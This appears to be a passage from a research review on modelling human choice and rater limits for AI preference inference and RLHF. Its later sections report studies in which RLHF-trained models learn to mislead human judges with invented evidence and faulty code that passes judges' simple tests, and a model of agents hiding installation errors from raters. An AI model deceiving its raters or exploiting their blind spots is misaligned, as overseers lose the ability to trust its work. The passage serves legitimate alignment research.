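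Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, partly answer the critics. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then replaced the details of what people saw and the feedback they received with generic words, leaving the choices in place. Across 27 experiments, the models lost 76% of what they had learned and predicted worse than chance. The strangeness of the altered text may have caused some of the loss, but these models clearly needed more than the sequence of choices.

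Namazova and colleagues raise a different objection, that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two swap after 50 rounds. A program that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will usually be right, because people rarely change machines. But if the program has to play the game itself, it will never switch. When Centaur played, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama did, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all.

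They also found that Centaur did not explore as people do in a task where the number of remaining choices varies, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task.

Other critics say that even perfect imitation would not explain the mind. In a commentary also titled *Centaur*, they object that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, and says it would fit almost any data with regular patterns.

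Centaur's creators have partly accepted this last criticism. The grant proposal *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale* (Binz, 2026) calls Centaur a black box that is "not explanatory in itself" and proposes models with built-in assumptions about memory, learning and planning. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, the team did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's study before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the site that the broader programme "is not refuted", but that the critics had shifted the burden of proof.

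### Tasks the model has never seen

An assistant will often meet situations that no experiment has covered, so performance on unfamiliar tasks matters more than performance on new participants. Oh and Gobet measured both. On Psych-101, their eight best-matched models performed almost identically, with results equivalent to giving each choice a participant made a probability of 58% to 60%. On eighteen experiments outside the training data, the results ranged from 36% to 45%, and larger models did better. All fourteen models beat the best untrained language model on familiar experiments, but only three did on unfamiliar ones.

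Centaur is larger than any of these models, and the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues found that it predicted behaviour in new tasks better than a model without its extra training, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. But Namazova and colleagues found that a specialised model predicted people's behaviour better than Centaur did in a card-sorting test that Centaur had not trained on. In this test, people have to discover an unstated rule and notice when it changes. When Centaur took the test itself, it made many more errors than people do. So training on many experiments helps with new ones, but not reliably enough to replace a good model of a particular task.

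These results concern people in general, but an assistant needs to understand its own user. In the 2026 study, giving language models facts about each participant, such as age, education and clinical diagnosis, made almost no difference to how well they predicted that person's choices. The study also found that training language models to be useful assistants makes them worse at predicting people, so an assistant's unaided guesses about its user's mistakes may be worse than those of the model it was built from.

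### What a predictor can contribute

To infer preferences, an observer needs P(D | R, θ), the probability of the behaviour given the person's wants and limits. Centaur gives the probability of the next choice given a text, with no separate place for R or θ. An observer could try describing the wants in the text. For the lunches, one version of the instructions would say that the person prefers A and another that they prefer B, and the observer would see which made the record more probable. This works only if the model responds to the instructions as a person with those wants would. Liu and Ding's results give reason to doubt this, since Centaur predicted well even when the instructions were missing or false.

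A predictor could also show how someone would choose under better conditions. If it could reliably predict where the diner would eat after a reminder, the observer would have good evidence of what the diner wants without having to remind them. But the person's record doesn't include that situation, and these models are least reliable about situations missing from the record.

A more secure use of a learned model is to find what a written model leaves out. Binz and colleagues studied people choosing between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated an explanation from the records, which was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 182 and Centaur scored 73, where lower is better. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed,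 and found that people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A weighted average of the two strategies scored 72, so a simple, readable rule now predicted as well as the black-box Centaur.

The researchers learned from Centaur that the first rule was incomplete, but they had to work out what was missing. The improved rule also doesn't show whether people count ratings as a shortcut or because they think it is the right way to decide. *BehaviorBench* (2026) notes that most existing benchmarks test only whether models can predict behaviour, so high scores on them are little evidence that a model can infer a person's hidden traits.

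### Building theory into a learned model

Several researchers have combined the two approaches. Bourgin and colleagues (2019) trained networks first on choices generated by psychological theories and then on real human choices. Theory gives the network a sensible starting point, as perfect planning did in Shah's rational-start method, and data can then correct it. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, point out that this work aimed to predict choices accurately, not to reproduce how people decide. After the second stage of training, the network may not contain the theory in a form anyone can read.

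In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), Binz and Schulz instead build the theory into the structure of their model, CORE. It reads an experiment as a sequence of speech sounds and stores associations in several layers of memory. Old associations fade at a rate that depends on the context, and the model stores only what its memory did not predict. The researchers chose these principles, and the model learned its parameters from 7 million choices in 137 experiments.

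CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with about 100,000 times fewer parameters. CORE had been trained on other sessions of the same experiments, so the comparison did not test it on new tasks. When run as a simulated participant in the experiments, it reproduced 50 of 67 known effects, including all 11 about exploration but only 4 of 6 about planning. A version without forgetting reproduced 42 of the 67.

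This is good evidence that a few principles of memory explain a lot of behaviour in the laboratory. It is less useful for separating what people want from their cognitive limits, because CORE has forgetting rates but no reward function. Those rates also describe how quickly the program loses information from a transcript, so an observer can't use them to infer how often a diner forgets a restaurant.

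### Learning a person's rules

Cousins and colleagues restrict the learned model more tightly so that a person can read it. They study people who choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In their model, the person choosing first simplifies each fact about a patient, for example by treating "number of dependents" as "none" or "some", then combines the simplified facts.

They derive this form from axioms. One is that the order in which the patients appear doesn't matter. Another is that the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C. With the Boltzmann rule, for instance, someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must choose A over C 88% of the time, because the odds multiply. If the effects of changing two facts also combine in a fixed way, and every probability of choice can occur, the model has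 to take the form

P(choose x over y) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(yᵢ)])

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of fact i for the two patients, hᵢ is the rule that turns that fact into points, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference in the patients' points into a probability. The program learns each hᵢ from the person's choices. A more flexible version lets one fact change how the person evaluates the other facts.

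The axioms are weaker than those of classical choice theory, but together they still give each patient a single total, so the model can't represent someone who tends to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 15 people in one study, 40 people in another, and five simulated people whose rules they knew. They used 70% of each person's choices for fitting and the rest for testing.

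| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum of the facts (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion model, which also uses response times | 89% | 88% | Not tested |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

With real people, the learned rules predicted hardly any better than a weighted sum. Their advantage is that they can reveal patterns the weighted sum misses. In the rules learned for one participant, having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and the years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The weighted sum missed both patterns. For a simulated person, the learned rules recovered the real thresholds, such as an extra point for waiting more than six years.

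As with the phone contracts, the formula doesn't show whether such a threshold is a preference or a limit. The participant may believe that a parent of one deserves a kidney as much as a parent of four, or may have ignored the number of children to make a hard choice more quickly.

### An assistant that reasons like its user

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should learn to build systems that reason as their users do, at least for high-stakes decisions. They asked 150 people in the United States to compare three equally accurate kinds of AI. One reasons like a thoughtful, informed person, another explains itself truthfully but reasons in an unfamiliar way, and the last can't explain itself. About 87% could imagine situations where they would prefer the human-like system. In 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting, a statistically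 clear majority chose the human-like system.

Many people in the survey liked the idea, but the wording may have encouraged them. The idea was described as "thoughtful" and "informed", which are more attractive words than "foreign", the word used for the alternative. The question also assumed that both options were equally accurate, which developers can't promise. Keswani and colleagues see no reason in principle why human-like reasoning must reduce accuracy, and the kidney results fit that view. The researchers also accept that models which capture reasoning in one area often fail in others.

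More than a quarter of participants considered it essential that a system decide as they would "with sufficient time and information". A system that copied a user's actual reasoning would not do this, because it would also copy the mistakes the user makes when tired or rushed.

Keswani and colleagues propose asking people for their reasons as well as their choices, and letting them edit the resulting model. They give the example of a hiring manager who claims to value a range of educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. The choices could reflect what the manager really wants, or a bias the manager would like to lose. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the system show the manager the conflict and ask whether to change the model or the decision.

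## Does this matter when AI systems learn from ratings and instructions?

Developers of language models ask raters which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict the choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Inferring preferences from the raters' choices requires a behaviour model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule applied to two answers. In the version that *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) describes, β is 1, so if raters choose answer A over answer B 88% of the time, the reward for A must be about 2 higher. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that enough comparisons determine every reward up to a constant, provided that raters follow the rule and see everything relevant.

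The Boltzmann rule accounts for random mistakes but not for raters skipping paragraphs. Suppose answer A starts well and ends with a dangerous error, while answer B is plain and correct. Raters who read both to the end choose B 88% of the time, and raters who stop before the error choose it 27% of the time. If only 30% reach the end, B wins 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.27 ≈ 45% of comparisons. The reward model gives the dangerous answer the higher reward, however many ratings it learns from. A developer who knew that 30% of raters reach the end could correct the result by also collecting ratings of A without its ending. Those ratings would give the 27% figure, and the developer could then calculate the 88% from the overall 45%.

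### How much do raters read?

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers and recorded which words 300 raters uncovered with the mouse. Raters paused on about 55% of the words. The skipped words clustered near the ends of answers, and raters skipped more of the answer they rejected, so they were not just passing over words like "the", as even careful readers do. Some of this skipping is sensible, since a rater who has found a serious fault has little reason to read on.

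Raters who agreed with each other had covered about as much of the text as raters who disagreed, so de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the ratings. But two raters will also agree if they both miss an error in the last paragraph. The answers were also short, averaging about 140 words. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters spent about seven minutes on each comparison of long answers to difficult questions.

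The evidence on whether more time helps is mixed. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better than people in a hurry. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking AI suggestions spent 55 seconds on average whether they were right or wrong, and that those who spent longer overall "corrected" more things that were already right. The first study is better evidence about what extra time does, because the experimenters set the time. In the second, people chose how long to spend and may have lingered when they were unsure.

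RLHF can also make a hurried rater's job harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. They saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

| Task | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Incorrect outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
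|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 43%, 59% | 41%, 65% |
| Questions, general reward model | 41%, 48% | 47%, 70% |
| Programs | 31%, 46% | Up 18 points |

RLHF barely made the outputs more accurate, but people approved them more often. In the first row, people did worse than chance after RLHF. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write programs that were harder to read. Everyone had the same time limit for a given task, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors more time would have prevented. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

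### Checking an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a whole task, such as changing a program and testing it, and leaves a person to check the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants still left the defect in place in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes when they missed a defect and 10.8 minutes when they dealt with it, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

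A recent failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the checks had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a rater's attention depends on what they have just seen, and a single value of β can't describe it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar concern, that ratings of answers may shift systematically as the rater's state changes during a session.

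Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even an attentive rater may see only a log of the agent's work. Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees observations o and forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that the sequence of events s took place. If G(s) is what that sequence is really worth to the rater, they judge the log by

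V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

The sum runs over s, and the rater compares two logs by applying the Boltzmann rule to their values of V.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install a second package, with the option of suppressing error messages. The table is for a rater who sees a log that mentions only the drivers and thinks there is a 20% chance that the log hides a failure.

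| What happened | True worth | What the log shows | Worth in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | Drivers installed | −1 |
| The second installation failed openly | −4 | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 |
| The second installation failed and the agent hid it | −9 | Drivers installed | −1 |

The value of −1 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9). The rater prefers the hidden failure to the open one, although it is worse by their own standards, so RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. If the rater values a hidden failure r lower than an open one, hiding a failure earns a better rating whenever the probability they assign to a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r). Here r is 5, so the threshold is 50%.

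A more suspicious rater removes this incentive but also gives a lower score to an agent that honestly stopped after the drivers. The agent may therefore attempt an installation that isn't worth the risk, or prove what it did by printing long logs that the rater doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding deceptive inflation. They prove that if each sequence of events always produces the same log, any worse policy that RLHF selects over the best one must show at least one of these faults.

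To recover G from the ratings, an observer needs to know B for every log, and B depends on what the rater expects of the agent. Even knowing B may not be enough, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the observer can learn only the average of their values from the ratings. The true values are 11 for both cases, but 1 without suppression and 21 with it would fit the ratings equally well. An agent trained on those incorrect values would learn to suppress error messages.

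Lang and colleagues proved that when no such ambiguity remains, a small error in B causes only a small error in G. They also simulated four cases. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them, while a version that knew B found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

### Modelling what the rater believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a rater's belief as a list of features, each with a strength, because people don't form probabilities over every sequence of events an agent might have produced. Each feature's believed strength is multiplied by its value to the rater, and the rating is the sum of these products. The true worth is the same sum calculated with the actual strengths.

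Suppose a rater gives 2 points to a piece of code that works but has a security hole they didn't notice, and −6 to another piece that works but has a hole they did notice. The two pieces have the same features, so the ratings look contradictory to an observer who ignores the rater's beliefs. If the observer knows what the rater noticed, they can infer that working code is worth 2 and a security hole −8, so the first piece is also worth −6. Without the second rating, a reward function that favoured security holes would fit equally well.

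In general, the observer must know which features matter to the rater, how strongly the rater believes each is present in the rated examples, and how strongly each is present in the outputs to be judged. The features the rater believes are present must also vary enough across the rated examples to determine the value of everything that can occur. Lang and Forré call a model "complete" if it meets this condition.

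Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the observer know the rater's exact features. A longer list of features will do if the observer can use weighted sums of its entries to compute both the rater's actual features and what the rater believes them to be. The longer list may leave more ambiguity, so it needs more varied examples. They suggest taking such a list from the internal workings of a large AI model, but they report no experiment. A developer who knows that a rater missed a security hole could simply point it out, so the method is more useful if a test on small programs can predict what raters will miss in large ones.

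### Research on raters' errors

In *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks how to train a model safely when raters have limited attention, biases and less expertise than the model. It assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory discover. This assumption suits code better than questions of taste, but it lets researchers measure raters' errors without first inferring their preferences.

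AISI asks whether developers should give more weight to confident ratings. Dissanayake and colleagues' results are discouraging, because in the first round participants' average confidence was 4.3 when they resolved a hidden defect and 4.1 when they missed it. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 participants who resolved one defect and missed another rated themselves almost a point more thorough, out of five, on the one they resolved.

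Giving raters more time to reflect can also mean collecting fewer ratings. If a rater is right 80% of the time after nine minutes and 70% after three, a majority vote of three quick raters takes the same total time as one slow rater. The vote is right 78% of the time if the raters' mistakes are independent, but only 70% if all three miss the same things. Whether the extra time is worth it therefore depends on whether hurried raters make independent mistakes or the same ones, and the skipped endings suggest that at least some of their mistakes coincide. AISI also wants studies of discussion between raters, help from weaker AI systems, and auditors who must stay alert while nearly everything they see is fine.

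In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call on cognitive scientists to study what AI systems should be aligned with, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how AI changes people's values, and what human feedback measures. They note that researchers have rarely applied decades of findings on biased judgement to ratings of open-ended text. The paper is a workshop proposal, so it raises these questions without answering them.

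*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer for ratings. Some raters have no opinion but must click something, some form one on the spot, and some take "helpful" to mean informative while others take it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating a question later, rewording it or swapping the order of the answers can expose the first two problems but not the third, because a rater can apply an unusual definition consistently. Removing the most inconsistent raters from a dataset changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that inconsistent ratings don't simply cancel out, but it doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right.

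### Is preference inference the right goal?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. On this view, a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. This is a good reason not to treat an inferred reward function as a definitive account of what someone values. But a good assistant still has to infer what its user wants, even when choosing lunch, and the people negotiating its standards also have limited attention and memory. The paper also recommends modelling people as making good use of limited mental resources.

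Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, favour training systems on stated principles over observed behaviour. People tend to agree with statements put to them and to choose the first or last option, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove these biases. The researchers add that people are better at stating rational rules than at following them. Their statistical point about bias is sound, but it is as much a reason to model behaviour better as to train on principles. For example, a developer can measure a preference for the first answer by swapping the order of the answers.

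Principles and instructions also come from people with cognitive limits. Someone who tells an assistant to "book the usual place" may have forgotten restaurant A. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that researchers have already extended the Boltzmann rule to spoken and written language, treating what people say as evidence of what they want. The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears, because Rodemann and colleagues accept that principles can draw on observations, and they favour using observed data to adjust systems after release.

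People may also have no settled preference to infer. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layers, from passing urges to lasting values, that change over time and are shaped partly by using technology. They want developers to govern how AI systems influence that process and to limit manipulation. If a question creates the preference it was meant to measure, an observer shouldn't treat every inconsistency as a mistake. But a system meant to avoid distorting people's tastes still has to recognise when a taste has changed. For example, it needs a model of attention to tell whether a viewer who stops watching thrillers has tired of them or the app has stopped showing them where the viewer looks.

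Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on learning the biases of simulated planners, later became less hopeful about inferring everything people value. He doubts that AI systems will need to infer values perfectly, and would rather build systems that start with an adequate understanding and keep learning as they act. But observing more behaviour doesn't correct a wrong model of it. After ten more lunches like the first ten, an assistant that assumes perfect memory would only be more certain that the diner prefers B. Continued learning helps if the assistant also asks questions, offers reminders and considers that its model may be wrong. Shah expected models of specific biases to be the better choice in the near term.

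### Using a rater's limits against them

A model of what people overlook also shows what an AI system could hide from them. In the programming study, Wen and colleagues first observed that human judges checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. They then rewarded the language model for passing the two simplest tests. This reward modelled the judges well. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the judges' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than the programs' correctness correlated with those verdicts (0.49). Training on this reward produced faulty programs that passed the judges' tests and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

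In Lang and colleagues' notation, that training maximised V, how good the work looks. A developer could use the same knowledge of the judges to estimate G, what the work is worth to them, and maximise G instead. Withholding this knowledge from developers would offer little protection, because ordinary RLHF can find raters' blind spots without anyone describing them. Limits on manipulation therefore have to cover what a system maximises as well as the information it has about the people it serves.
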